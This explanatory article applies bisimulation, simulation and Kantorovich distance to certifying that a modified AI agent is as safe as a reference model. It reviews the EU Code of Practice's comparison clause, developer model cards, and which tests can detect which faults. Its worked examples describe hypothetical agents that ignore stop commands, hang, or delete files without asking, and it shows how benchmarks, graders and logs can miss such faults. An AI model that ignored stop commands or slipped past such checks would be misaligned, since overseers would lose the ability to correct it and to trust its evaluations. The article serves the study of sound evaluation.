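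- The two idle states have the same score, so only the second term counts. All of the reference agent's probability is on working. Leaving 95% of it on the copy of working costs nothing, and moving 5% to deaf costs 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The distance between the agents is therefore 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

If the distance between two agents is 0.45, the average discounted totals of their scores differ by at most 0.45. (Here the totals are 9 and 8.55, so the difference is exactly 0.45.) Because this bound applies only to the average, the modified agent would pass a certificate with a margin of 0.5 even though, after one start in twenty, it ignores every stop command.

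Discounting can also give the more serious of two faults the smaller distance. Suppose another modified agent's stop command fails permanently 50 steps into the run. Its distance from the reference agent is 0.9⁵⁰ × 10, or about 0.05, so it counts as nine times closer than the agent that ignores the stop command in 5% of runs. With γ = 0.99, the agent that fails at step 50 has a distance of about 60 out of a possible 100, and the other has a distance of about 5. For an agent that works for hours, a distance is of little use unless the certificate also gives the discount factor.

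The distance depends just as much on R. If R scores only how well the agent completes tasks, two agents can be at distance 0 even if one is deaf. The formula is also symmetric, so a safer model also counts as different. Replacing |R(s) − R(t)| with only the amount by which the modified model falls short would make the measure one-way. What margin to accept and how many tests are needed to show that a model is within it are separate statistical questions.

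Abichandani and colleagues at SAP adapt the distance to language-model agents. The states of a conversation rarely come with ready-made scores, so they replace the difference in scores with a comparison of the agent's actions. A language model compares two actions, such as messages or tool calls, and assigns a difference of 0 if each implies the other, 1 if they contradict each other, and 0.5 otherwise. Computing the Kantorovich distance for conversations takes too much computation, so they average over pairs of independently drawn runs and train a small neural network to estimate the result.

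Under independent pairing, an agent that chooses between two contradictory actions by tossing a coin disagrees with itself half the time, so its distance from an identical copy is above zero, whereas the Kantorovich distance would be zero. The SAP researchers use the distance of a state from itself to measure how inconsistent a single agent is across repeated runs. They prove that if this distance is 0.1, at least 80% of the agent's choices in that state fall into one class of equivalent actions.

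Abichandani and colleagues then fine-tuned small Qwen models to lower the measure and tested them on two benchmarks of tool-using tasks. In seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, progress on the tasks varied less between repeated runs, by up to 50.5%. In the eighth, it varied about 14% more, which they trace to a task that the fine-tuned agent failed more often. They stress that a consistent agent isn't necessarily correct, since one that fails the same way every time gets a perfect score.

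The method is promising for certification but unfinished, because it compares two runs of the same agent, and a certifier would need to compare runs of a modified model with runs of a reference model. If those runs are paired independently, some of the distance between the models would reflect only how variable each one is, and the certifier would have to separate that part out before setting a margin.

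### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, already gives developers in Europe a rule for when they may treat one model as safe by comparison with another. The Code is a voluntary way of showing compliance with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It appeared on 10 July 2025, and that version was still current on the Commission's page in September 2026. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

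The comparison, in Appendix 2 of the chapter, covers one risk at a time. The Code names four that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A model can be a "safe reference model" for a risk on three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter appeared, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
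2. The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code takes this for granted for a developer's own models.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The first condition is less strict than it looks, because a model from before July 2025 can qualify without having passed the kind of review the Code describes.

A second model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three further conditions:

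1. The developer, after going through the Code's process for identifying risks, foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
2. Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all lower than or equal to those of the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

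The developer must allow a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model, and explain in its report to the AI Office why both sets of conditions hold.

In return, the developer need not have independent experts evaluate the model for that risk, give outside researchers free access to it after release, or publish summaries of its safety report. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates of that report. Most of these exemptions remove outside scrutiny, so a mistake in the comparison is less likely to be noticed. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* presents the clause as one of several that keep the Code focused on the most advanced models. That is a fair reason for having it, since outside evaluators are scarce.

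The status can also lapse. If the reference model stops qualifying, the developer has six months to find another for which the comparison holds. Otherwise, the developer must meet all the requirements from which the second model was exempt.

Of the relations above, this is most like one-way simulation, because "lower than or equal" is a one-way comparison and the idea behind it is that a model which can do no more than a safe one is also safe. But a benchmark compares total scores, without checking that the reference model can match each step the modified model takes, as simulation requires. Suppose the reference model solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks and the modified model solves 38, including ten that the reference model cannot solve. The modified model passes the benchmark rule, although judging the reference model safe did not involve judging those ten abilities acceptable.

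The benchmark rule also makes sense only for capability tests, because on a test of how often a model refuses harmful requests, a lower score is worse. Lost safeguards fall under the third condition, which explicitly mentions safety mitigations and in that respect is stricter than one-way simulation. But it covers only known and foreseeable differences. An agent that no longer responds to some stop commands would have the same capability scores as before, and it would fail the third condition, under "loss of control", only if somebody had found the problem or had reason to expect it.

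Finally, simulation is transitive. If one model simulates a second and the second simulates a third, then the first simulates the third, and the same holds for longer chains. But negligible margins add up, so ten updates that each make a model half a point more capable leave it five points above the original. The Code offers some protection by requiring a recent reference model to have completed the full assessment, but Appendix 2 doesn't specify whether a model that used the exemptions can later serve as a reference model.

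### How developers rely on earlier evaluations

Developers make similar arguments under their own safety policies, usually in a model card or system card. One example is Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (September 2026). Google DeepMind had tested the previous version, Gemini 3.7 Flash, against its Frontier Safety Framework, which covers severe risks, and found that it reached none of the framework's tracked or critical capability levels. It assessed 3.8 Flash and found no meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance in the relevant domains. Based on the results for 3.7 Flash, it concluded that 3.8 Flash was unlikely to reach those levels either.

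The same card reports that the new version scored 5.4 percentage points worse than the old one on an automated multilingual safety test. Google DeepMind reviewed the flagged responses by hand and judged nearly all of them to be false alarms or not egregious. The argument from capabilities does not apply to a change like this. Google DeepMind knows about the change only because it reran the content safety tests on the new version.

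Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (July 2026) uses a different reference model for each of the two kinds of finding. It compares the new model with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on which it is based, for content safety, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most generally capable model that Google DeepMind had tested, for severe risks. The direct predecessor would have been a poor reference for severe risks because the new model is much more capable, scoring 54.2% against 38.3% on one programming test and 54.0% against 31.0% on another. An upper bound has to come from a stronger model, even if that model is less closely related. However, the card's benchmark table has no column for 3.1 Pro, so readers can't use it to check that 3.1 Pro is stronger than the new model.

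Some people doubt that one assessment can cover several models. When Google said in 2025 that it would publish a fuller safety report once per model family, a critic quoted by Fortune warned that fine-tuned versions can behave very differently from the model they started from. OpenAI instead tested two of its GPT-5.6 models again when it updated them in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the company gave them the same risk ratings as the earlier versions only after this testing. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of responses from one of the updated models, GPT-5.6 Sol, complied with policy, compared with 96.7% for the model it was replacing in ChatGPT. OpenAI saw no matching increase in undesirable responses in its online experiments and said it would keep monitoring.

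A new model sometimes matches or beats the reference model on benchmarks, and then somebody has to weigh the scores against other evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) uses the more capable Claude Mythos 5 as an upper bound for biological risk. Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests and slightly better on some. But Anthropic concluded from additional evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger in this domain, and that Opus 5 therefore stayed below the threshold for helping to develop novel weapons. A strict rule that every score be lower or equal would have blocked this conclusion, unless the differences counted as minor. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi accepts the reasoning, provided that Opus 5's lower price and higher speed don't change the answer. Price and speed affect how much harm a model of given ability can do, but a comparison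 of scores leaves them out.

Anthropic had rated the risk of Claude Fable 5 itself acting harmfully as "very low". It found nothing newly concerning in Opus 5, so it gave that model the same rating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed less than six weeks later, on 1 September. By then the company had raised its rating of this risk to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had left it less certain about how its models behave.

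## Describing a language model as a transition system

Before claiming any of these relations for a language model, a certifier has to say what the model's states and steps are. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it draws one at random, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The simplest description therefore takes the visible transcript, meaning everything in the conversation so far, as the state. Each emitted token is then a labelled step with a probability:

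h —x→ hx, with probability M(x | h)

Here h is a transcript, hx is that transcript with the token x added, and M(x | h) is the probability that model M assigns to x after h. The user's tokens extend the transcript in the same way but have no probabilities in this description. Abichandani and colleagues also describe agents this way, with the history of messages, tool calls and results as the state.

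This description leaves out the model's internal activity, which consists of billions of numbers, because the software can always recompute them from the transcript, apart from rounding differences. Hidden state is anything the tester cannot see that affects later behaviour, and a bare model run in this way has none.

The transcript is a record of the labels, so the trace identifies the state. The system is therefore deterministic in the earlier sense, even though its output is random, and by Park's result any two such systems with the same traces are bisimilar. But this result is no use for comparing language models if probabilities are left out. A language model normally gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the software excludes unlikely tokens, every model can produce every text. Two models with the same vocabulary would count as bisimilar even if one almost always refused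 to explain how to make a poison and the other almost never refused.

### Probabilistic bisimulation

Larsen and Skou (1989), in *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing (Preliminary Report)*, adapted bisimulation to systems governed by chance. Let P(s, a, C) be the probability that a system in state s takes an a-step into some state in the set C. Let R be an equivalence relation, which sorts the states into separate classes. R is a probabilistic bisimulation if, whenever s and t are in the same class,

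P(s, a, C) = P(t, a, C) for every label a and every class C.

Two states are bisimilar if some probabilistic bisimulation puts them in the same class. Panangaden (2008), in *Labelled Markov Processes*, illustrates why the definition uses classes. One system takes an a-step with probability 1/3 to a dead end and with probability 2/3 to a state where b is certain. Another has three a-steps of probability 1/3 each, one to a dead end and two to states where b is certain. No single step in the second system has probability 2/3, but the two that lead to states where b is certain add up to 2/3, so the systems are bisimilar.

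In this setting, somebody outside the system chooses the label. *Domain Theory, Testing and Simulation for Labelled Markov Processes* (van Breugel, Mislove and colleagues, 2005) describes a black box with one button per label. When the tester presses a button, it either goes down and the system changes state, or it stays up. The model's emitted tokens fit this description if we take M(x | h) to be the probability that button x goes down after transcript h. On the user's turn, the buttons for the user's tokens always go down.

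Suppose two models M and N have no hidden state, and M(x | h) = N(x | h) for every token x and every possible transcript h. Write (M, h) for the state of M after transcript h, and similarly for N. Let R be the equivalence relation whose classes are the pairs {(M, h), (N, h)}, one for each h.

1. From (M, h), the only x-step leads to (M, hx). So P((M, h), x, C) is M(x | h) if C is the class for hx, and 0 for any other class.
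2. From (N, h), in the same way, it is N(x | h) for the class for hx and 0 for any other.
3. These numbers are equal by assumption. If x is a user's token, both are 1.

R is therefore a probabilistic bisimulation, and the two models are bisimilar.

Two models without hidden state are bisimilar if they have equal trace distributions, meaning that every trace has the same probability in both. For a fixed choice of the user's messages, the probability of a run is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Dividing the probability of hx by the probability of h therefore gives M(x | h), as long as h has a probability above zero, so models with equal trace distributions also have equal values of M(x | h) for every such h.

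Equality on every possible transcript is a strong requirement. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ transcripts of 100 tokens, including texts that neither model is likely to write but that a user could paste in. Near-equality at each step, however, still allows large differences over a long output. Suppose the reference model never emits some forbidden token and the modified model emits it with probability 0.001 at every step. The two distributions then differ by only 0.1 percentage points at each step, but the modified model has a probability of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, of emitting the token at least once within 1,000 tokens.

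### Why mutual simulation and bisimilarity coincide

Simulation also has a probabilistic form. Desharnais (1999), in *Labelled Markov processes*, defines it for a general class of systems, including ones with a continuum of states, in which a state and a label together fix the probabilities of the next state. Let R be a relation that holds between every state and itself and that carries over along chains. Call a set of states closed if, for every state in it, the set also contains all the states that simulate that state according to R. R is a simulation if, whenever t simulates s according to R,

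P(s, a, A) ≤ P(t, a, A) for every label a and every closed set A.

Put loosely, t must be at least as likely as s to reach a state that is at least as capable.

Under this definition, two states that simulate each other are always bisimilar. Desharnais reports this for labelled Markov processes, as do van Breugel and colleagues. In *Probabilistic simulation*, Katoen and Noll (2009) give the result for Markov chains, which have no labels and where the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next, and add that this is "as opposed to transition systems!" *Comparative branching-time semantics for Markov chains* (Baier, Katoen and colleagues, 2005) sets out the whole family of such relations. Its conference version (Baier, Hermanns and colleagues, 2003) shows that the weak forms of mutual simulation and bisimilarity, which ignore internal steps, also coincide.

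For systems with a finite or countable set of states, the proof takes a few lines. We write s ≤ t if t simulates s. Suppose s ≤ t and t ≤ s, and let C be any class of states that all simulate each other.

1. For every closed set A, P(s, a, A) ≤ P(t, a, A) ≤ P(s, a, A), so the two probabilities are equal.
2. Let U be the set of all states that simulate the members of C, including C itself. U is closed.
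3. Let V be U without C. V is closed too. If v is in V and v ≤ w, then w is in U. If w were in C, then v and the members of C would simulate each other, and v would be in C as well.
4. Hence P(s, a, C) = P(s, a, U) − P(s, a, V) = P(t, a, U) − P(t, a, V) = P(t, a, C).

So mutual simulation is itself a probabilistic bisimulation.

The subtraction in the last line has no counterpart in a system of open choices, where a state that can reach both U and V may or may not be able to reach C. When steps have probabilities, adding a bad branch lowers the probability of the good one. Suppose again that the modified agent in the deaf pair goes deaf in 5% of starts. The working state and its copy form a closed set, which the reference agent reaches with probability 1 and the modified agent with probability 0.95. The modified agent therefore no longer simulates the reference agent, but the reference agent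 still simulates the modified agent.

For the same reason, formulas no longer need negation to separate the two agents. Desharnais uses a version of Hennessy-Milner logic in which ⟨a, q⟩φ is true at a state if the probability of an a-step to a state where φ is true is greater than q. The formula ⟨start, 0.95⟩⟨stop, 0⟩T is true of the reference agent, which always starts in a way that allows a stop, and false of the modified agent, which does so with probability exactly 0.95. Desharnais proves that this logic, which has "and" but no negation, separates any two states that are not bisimilar.

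For a bare model, one-way simulation amounts to bisimilarity. If the reference model simulates the modified model, it must emit each token with at least the modified model's probability. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so they must be equal. A certifier therefore can't use one-way simulation to express that a bare model is "no worse" than the original, because a model that refuses more often must do something else less often. Instead, the certifier has to name the events that matter and limit their probabilities.

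Mutual simulation and bisimilarity can therefore differ only where the description leaves open a choice that the labels don't reveal. A user may type anything, and Panangaden stresses that these models assign no probabilities to the environment's behaviour, but the two relations still coincide because the label shows what the user chose. Kwiatkowska and Norman study systems that combine such external choices with chance and with internal choices, which the system resolves in an unspecified way. Of these, only the internal choices can make the two relations differ.

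### A coin flipped early or late

Two probabilistic systems can have equal trace distributions without being bisimilar. For example, two agents might each do a task and then either ask for approval or skip that step. One flips a fair coin when it has to decide, while the other flips it at the start of the run and acts on the result later.

- Late coin: idle —start→ working (probability 1), working —ask→ asked (½), working —skip→ skipped (½)
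- Early coin: idle′ —start→ careful (½), idle′ —start→ careless (½), careful —ask→ asked′ (1), careless —skip→ skipped′ (1)

Both agents produce "start, ask" with probability ½ and "start, skip" with probability ½, so nobody could distinguish them by their logs, however many runs were recorded. But the agents are not bisimilar. After the start, the late-coin agent is always in the state "working", which asks with probability ½. The early-coin agent is in a state that asks with probability 1 or in one that asks with probability 0, and neither can share a class with "working". The formula ⟨start, 0⟩⟨ask, ½⟩T, which means that a start can lead to a state where asking is more likely than not, is true only of the early-coin agent.

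The example follows one that van Breugel and colleagues use to explain why a tester must be able to copy a system partway through a run.

The difference can also matter to people who never run a test. Suppose a company sets up an agent once, saves it after the start, and opens 1,000 customer sessions from the saved copy. With the late coin, about 500 sessions skip approval. With the early coin, either all of them do or none do. Each session taken alone carries the same risk, but the company could lose far more in one day. (If each run contained two decisions, ordinary logs would be enough. The early-coin agent would skip both with probability ½, and the late-coin agent with probability ¼.)

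A bare model cannot be an early-coin agent, because it has nowhere to keep the result of the flip. If a user asks the model to think of a playing card but not name it, the model stores no card. When the user later asks which card it chose, the model generates an answer from the transcript, and a second run from the same transcript may give a different card.

### Sources of hidden state

Many models write a passage of reasoning before each answer, and the developer may hide that passage from the user. If the software deletes each passage once the answer is complete, a certifier can treat the whole answer as one step. The probability of that step is the sum over all the passages that could have led to the answer, and the visible transcript is a complete state between answers. If the software keeps hidden reasoning for later turns, the visible transcript is no longer a complete state, because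 the model can pick the ace of spades in its reasoning and name it ten messages later. The certifier then needs to see the reasoning or make a weaker claim.

Memory between sessions has a similar effect over a longer period. An agent that saves notes about a user may respond differently in two sessions with identical transcripts, because the notes differ. Test runs are also not independent, because one run can leave notes that change the next. Clearing the memory before each test solves both problems, but the tests then cover only an agent with no notes, while a customer's agent will have saved some after a month of use.

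A company may also serve several models under one name and use a router, a program that decides which model handles a request. A router that picks a model at random for each message behaves like the late coin, while one that picks at random once per session behaves like the early coin. If the choice depends on how busy the servers are, each model may have no stable probability of being chosen, and a tester at night may get a different mixture of models than customers get at noon. Hardware can have a similar but milder effect. Abichandani and colleagues point out that floating-point rounding and differences between machines can change an agent's behaviour even when the history is fixed and the software always picks the most likely token.

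Tools and users bring in state from outside the model. Abichandani and colleagues count the contents of databases and the preferences of users as part of the true state, which the agent never observes directly. They use the history in place of that state. This is reasonable for describing the agent's behaviour, since the agent acts on the history alone. But what a database returns next depends on its contents, and the history gives probabilities for that only if we know how likely each possible set of contents was at the start.

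When nobody knows the probabilities, the choice is open and the literal gap returns. Suppose the reference agent submits long jobs to a server that accepts cancellations, while the modified agent uses a newer service that sometimes passes jobs to a machine that ignores cancellations. Both submissions are logged as "submit", and nobody knows how often the service uses that machine. As with the deaf pair, the two agents simulate each other. If the service's operator then reports that 5% of jobs go to that machine, mutual simulation fails, as it did in the calculation above.

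A certifier can supply the missing probabilities by testing both agents with the same simulated user and the same sandboxed tools, whose probabilities the certifier controls. The resulting claim holds for that user and those tools. Desharnais describes a translation that instead gives equal probability to each alternative in a finite open choice, and offers it to people who already assume that the alternatives are equally likely. A certifier with no grounds for that assumption would be making up the probabilities, which is harder to defend.

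### When a grader gives different texts one label

Two models that phrase the same answer differently have different traces, so certificates usually compare labels that a human or automated grader assigns to the texts. Comparing labels can introduce branching even when neither model has hidden state.

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out some old backups. The reference agent always replies "OK", and then asks before deleting with probability ½ and deletes without asking with probability ½. The modified agent has two replies:

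- With probability ½ it writes "OK, I'll check with you first", and then it always asks.
- With probability ½ it writes "OK, on it", and then it always deletes without asking.

The grader labels each of these replies "accepts" and labels the next action "asks" or "deletes". Under these labels, both agents produce "accepts, asks" half the time and "accepts, deletes" half the time. But the modified agent is now an early-coin agent, so "accepts" leads to two different states. A reader can see the result of the flip in the transcript of the reply but not in the label "accepts".

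Grouping texts does no harm if any two transcripts with the same labels so far also have the same probabilities for the next label. The relation "same labels so far" is then a probabilistic bisimulation, because all transcripts in a class have the same probability that the next label is m, and that step always leads to the class for the old labels followed by m. Two agents that both meet this condition are bisimilar in the grader's labels if their label sequences have equal probabilities. Katoen and Noll also use the term "lumping equivalent" for bisimilar. The modified agent fails the condition, since one kind of "accepts" leads to asking with probability 1 and the other with probability 0.

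A certifier can look for this failure in stored logs without running any new tests. Of 200 logged runs of the modified agent, about 100 would contain the promise to check. All of those runs, and none of the others, would continue with a question. This method works only if somebody thinks to sort the replies by that promise. Abichandani and colleagues define two actions as equivalent if each implies the other. A grader that used this definition to label texts would have given these two replies different labels. It would also separate many replies whose differences have no consequences, so more modifications that are harmless would fail.

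### Bare model or whole agent

The relation between two systems depends on where the certifier draws the boundary around them. The table assumes the certifier compares full texts rather than a grader's labels.

| What the certificate covers | Complete state | What equal trace distributions leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model with fixed sampling settings | Visible transcript | Nothing, since they imply bisimilarity |
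| Model whose software keeps hidden reasoning | Transcript and reasoning | When the model settled a later choice |
| Agent with memory and tools in a fixed test environment | Transcript, reasoning, notes and the contents of the tools | The same, and behaviour in any other environment |
| Agent in real use | The same, plus users and outside services | Trace distributions may not exist, because some choices have no known probabilities |

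If two bare models are bisimilar and a developer puts them into the same software, with the same tools and memory, the resulting agents are bisimilar too. This can be proved by pairing states of the two agents that have the same transcript, notes and tools. The surrounding software responds only to the tokens it receives, so whatever one agent's tools or users can do next, the other's can do as well, even when more than one next step is possible.

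Two agents can be bisimilar even if the models inside them are not. Suppose the modified model gives instructions for making a poison and the reference model refuses, but both run behind a filter that replaces every reply on that subject with one standard message. The agents, which include the filter, may then be bisimilar. A certificate for the modified agent would be correct, but it would not apply to the modified model without the filter, and anyone can run the model that way if the developer publishes the weights.

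Two agents with identical weights can also behave differently if they have different system prompts (the developer's standing instructions at the top of the transcript), tools or temperatures (the setting that controls how random the sampling is). A certificate that identifies the modified model only by its weights allows all of these to vary.

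## Choosing tests by what they can observe

Once a certifier has settled which system the certificate covers, the tests have to match the claim. A test that records only answers cannot support a claim about how the system would respond to stop commands that nobody sent, no matter how often it is run. Van Glabbeek sorts equivalences by the tests they need, imagining the system inside a black box with displays, switches, lamps and buttons. Each extra control gives the tester a new power. Two systems are equivalent for a given box if the tester can make the same observations on both. A certifier can start from the relation in the certificate and use this scheme to work out which powers the tests need.

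### Recording a run and seeing that it has ended

The simplest box shows only the name of each action as the system performs it. The tester writes the names down and can stop watching at any time. These observations establish trace equivalence, which does not distinguish the two systems in any of the three pairs. An answer to a benchmark question is an observation of this kind.

If the display goes blank when the system can do nothing more, the tester can also record that a run has ended. Tests that record this check for completed trace equivalence. They separate the hang pair, because only the modified agent can produce "start" followed by a blank display. They don't separate the deaf pair or the approval pair, because the two agents in each have the same complete runs.

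It can be hard to tell that a run has ended. As van Glabbeek points out, if the last action's name stays on the display, the tester may think the action is still going on. An evaluation with a 30-minute time limit has the same problem, because it treats a slow run and a hung run alike. A distilled model on faster hardware might then appear to hang less often than its teacher, even though the two behave identically. The software around the agent can help by reporting whether a request to the model or to a tool is still outstanding.

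### Sending commands that the agent may refuse

The next box gives the tester a switch to block each action. If the system can take none of the unblocked actions, it stands still and the display goes blank. The tester then writes down the trace and the set of unblocked actions, which together make up a failure as defined earlier. These tests establish failures equivalence.

They separate the deaf pair as well as the hang pair. After "start", the tester blocks everything except "stop". The reference agent always stops, while the modified agent sometimes stands still. With a real agent, the tester sends a stop command partway through a task and checks whether the agent obeys. (An agent that ignores the command will probably carry on working, which is just as easy to see.)

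A suite that tries only one command per run can miss a serious fault. Suppose that in each run the reference agent accepts either a stop command or a request to hand over to a person, but never both, and can always continue. The modified agent can behave the same way, but it sometimes starts in a state where it refuses both. If each run tries one command, the two agents give the same results, because each sometimes refuses to stop and sometimes refuses to hand over. The tester can find the fault only by trying both commands at the same point in one run. This example is adapted from one van Glabbeek uses to show that trying single actions establishes less than failures equivalence.

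Ending the run at the first refusal can also hide a fault. In another adapted example, each agent has two ways to start:

- Reference: start(stop + continue·delete) + start(hand over + continue·archive)
- Modified: start(stop + continue·archive) + start(hand over + continue·delete)

Both agents have the same failures. After "start", each offers either "stop" and "continue" or "hand over" and "continue", and after "start, continue" each offers either "delete" or "archive". But the reference agent deletes files only in runs where a stop command would have worked, and the modified agent deletes them only in runs where it would have been refused. To detect this difference, the tester has to send the stop command, see the agent refuse it, and let the run continue. A failure trace is a record of a run that includes refusals along the way. A test suite that shuts down the sandbox after scoring the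 refusal does not collect failure traces.

### Seeing which actions are on offer

A further box has a lamp for each action, and whenever the system stands still, the lamps show which actions it is ready to take. The tester can therefore see that two actions are available at the same moment. Attempting actions on a single copy cannot show this, because if the first attempt succeeds, the system has already moved on. If the tester reads the lamps only at the end of a run, the tests establish readiness equivalence, which is slightly stricter than failures equivalence. If the tester reads them throughout the run, the tests establish ready trace equivalence. Neither way of reading the lamps separates the approval pair, because the working state and the rigged state both light only the "ask" lamp.

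A language model's list of next-token probabilities is the closest thing it has to lamps. Almost every token has a probability above zero, so almost every lamp is lit, and the useful information is in the probabilities themselves. For a bare model, whose visible transcript is its complete state, these probabilities describe the next step exactly. A tester who has them for both models can compare the models' next steps after a given transcript without sampling, but there are far too many transcripts to check them all.

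Many actions that matter to a safety review take more than one token. To calculate the probability that an agent asks for approval, the tester would have to add up the probabilities of every text that counts as asking, so sampling is usually easier. The tester also cannot rely on the list of tools the software provides, since the model may never use some of them.

### Copying a system partway through a run

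Forking a system means saving its state partway through a run and continuing from that state several times. Van Glabbeek gives the tester a device that copies the system at any moment, so the tester observes a tree instead of a sequence. An undo button that takes the system back one step also works. Evaluators can do something similar by replaying a transcript up to a chosen message and sampling a new continuation, or by restoring a snapshot of an agent's virtual machine.

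If the tester can copy the agent but records only the actions that each copy takes, the tests can establish only mutual simulation, so they separate none of the three pairs. They do separate a(bc + bd) from abc + abd. The tester starts the agent (a), makes two copies and asks for approval in each (b). One copy can proceed (c) while the other stands down (d) only if both outcomes were still possible after the start.

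The tester has to copy the systems at the right moment. Ulidowski's *Equivalences on Observable Processes* describes a closely related pair of systems that a tester can tell apart by copying them after the first step, but not by copying them before it, when the copies are simply separate runs.

A tester who can copy the system and also see refusals can establish ready simulation equivalence. This equivalence distinguishes the two members of the hang pair and of the deaf pair, but not those of the approval pair. Lamps then give the tester no further information, because the tester can try each action on a separate copy.

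A test that compares two bare models can fork both from a transcript of the reference model, since any transcript is a possible state of either. If the agents keep private notes, it is safer to fork each from its own runs and compare the results over many runs. An agent given another agent's transcript lacks the notes it would have written along the way, and it may never be in that state in real use.

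### The Bloom-Istrail-Meyer theorem

A more elaborate test might distinguish the approval pair. A tester could place the agent inside a larger program, with monitors, filters, simulated users and further copies of the agent, and read the whole program's log. Bloom and colleagues use "context" to mean a program with a gap for the system under test. Their theorem, discussed earlier, covers contexts built from rules in the GSOS format, a kind of structured operational semantics (rules that define which steps a program can take).

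A GSOS rule says when a combination of components can take a step. It may impose conditions of only two kinds: that a component can take a certain step, or that it cannot. The combination then turns into a new one, which may contain the original components, the states they have just reached, and several copies of either. For example, the program "run P, then run Q" needs this rule:

- If P can take no step, and Q can take a step b to Q′, then "P, then Q" can take a step b to Q′.

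For finitely branching systems P and Q, the theorem states that these two claims are equivalent:

1. P and Q are ready simulation equivalent.
2. For every GSOS context C, the programs C[P] and C[Q] have the same complete runs.

To see why the first claim implies the second, suppose that Q ready-simulates P and some rule lets C[P] take a step. If the rule requires that P can do a, then Q can do a too, and can reach a state that ready-simulates the one P reaches. If the rule requires that P cannot do b, then Q cannot do b either, because the two have the same actions available. The same rule therefore applies to C[Q], and the two resulting programs again differ only in parts related by ready simulation. The argument repeats until C[P] can take no more steps, at which point C[Q] can't either. Every complete run of C[P] is therefore a complete run of C[Q], and the converse holds because P also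 ready-simulates Q.

For the other direction, Bloom and colleagues turn the formulas that characterise ready simulation, in which negation applies only to single actions, into test programs. A test program runs the agent one step at a time and copies the agent wherever the formula contains "and". It writes t in the log when the agent takes a step that the formula requires, and f when the agent takes a forbidden one. The agent satisfies the formula exactly when some complete run has all the required t's and no f.

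In the deaf pair, the formula is ⟨start⟩¬⟨stop⟩T. The program starts the agent, writes t, tries to stop it, and writes f if the stop works. The modified agent can produce a log with a t and no f, while the reference agent's log always contains both.

The approval pair goes undetected because the working state and the rigged state both offer only "ask", so no condition in a GSOS rule can tell them apart. A tester could copy the rigged agent a thousand times, ask in every copy, and get a thousand approvals. But the working agent could also give a thousand approvals, since each request is an open choice and the description allows the same outcome every time. The modified agent contains a copy of the reference agent, so it can also produce every log that the reference agent can. The two agents therefore have the same set of possible logs.

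One could add an operator that gives a signal whenever its two arguments are not bisimilar. Bloom and colleagues reject this as begging the question, since a similar operator could make any other distinction observable, including the one between a system with one step labelled a and a system with two identical ones. Also, no algorithm could always decide whether the operator should give the signal. Bloom and colleagues also show that rules cannot safely combine conditions about what a component can do two steps ahead with conditions about what it cannot do, because such rules can define a process that can take a step if and only if it cannot, which is a contradiction.

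Ulidowski finds a similar limit by classifying tests. A local test works on each copy of the system separately and combines the results only at the end. Sending a command, seeing a refusal and making a copy are all local. Ulidowski proves that once a tester can do these three things, adding other local tests doesn't distinguish any more systems. The result also covers systems with internal steps that the tester can't see.

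### Abramsky's tests

A test for bisimilarity has to examine every possible branch. Abramsky's *Observation Equivalence as a Testing Equivalence* (1987) provides such tests. In Ulidowski's presentation, the key addition is an operator ∀, where ∀t succeeds if every possible run of the test t from the current state succeeds.

To apply this to the approval pair, let O(t, p) be the set of outcomes test t can have from state p, and let t be "ask, then proceed".

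- From the rigged state, t always succeeds, so O(t, rigged) = {success} and O(∀t, rigged) = {success}.
- From the working state, t can succeed or fail, so O(t, working) = {success, failure} and O(∀t, working) = {failure}.

The test "start, then ∀t" can therefore succeed on the modified agent but never on the reference agent. It follows the formula ⟨start⟩[ask]⟨proceed⟩T step by step. For finitely branching systems without internal steps, tests with this power can distinguish any two systems that are not bisimilar.

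The table summarises what each power establishes.

| What the tester can do | Example from evaluation practice | Relation established | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the actions | A benchmark answer | Trace equivalence | None |
| Record them and see that a run has ended | A hung run | Completed trace equivalence | Hang |
| Also see a refusal at the end of a run | A refused stop command | Failures equivalence | Hang, deaf |
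| See every action on offer at the end of a run | Token probabilities | Readiness equivalence | Hang, deaf |
| Copy the system, but only record actions | A replayed transcript | Mutual simulation | None |
| Copy the system and see refusals | A restored environment, with a different command for each copy | Ready simulation equivalence | Hang, deaf |
| Examine every branch | Repeated sampling, as an approximation | Bisimilarity | Hang, deaf, approval |

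The objection to ∀ is that nobody can carry it out, because the tester would have to know that no further outcome exists, and no number of runs proves that. Ulidowski calls such experiments too powerful because they make unobservable behaviour observable. Milner had earlier justified them by supposing that the weather decides every nondeterministic choice, that there are only finitely many kinds of weather, and that the tester controls it. Van Glabbeek reports that Milner later noticed that allowing only finitely many kinds of weather limits how many branches a system can have. A tester who controlled the weather would also learn too much, because they would see which weather leads to which step, and bisimilarity doesn't depend on that.

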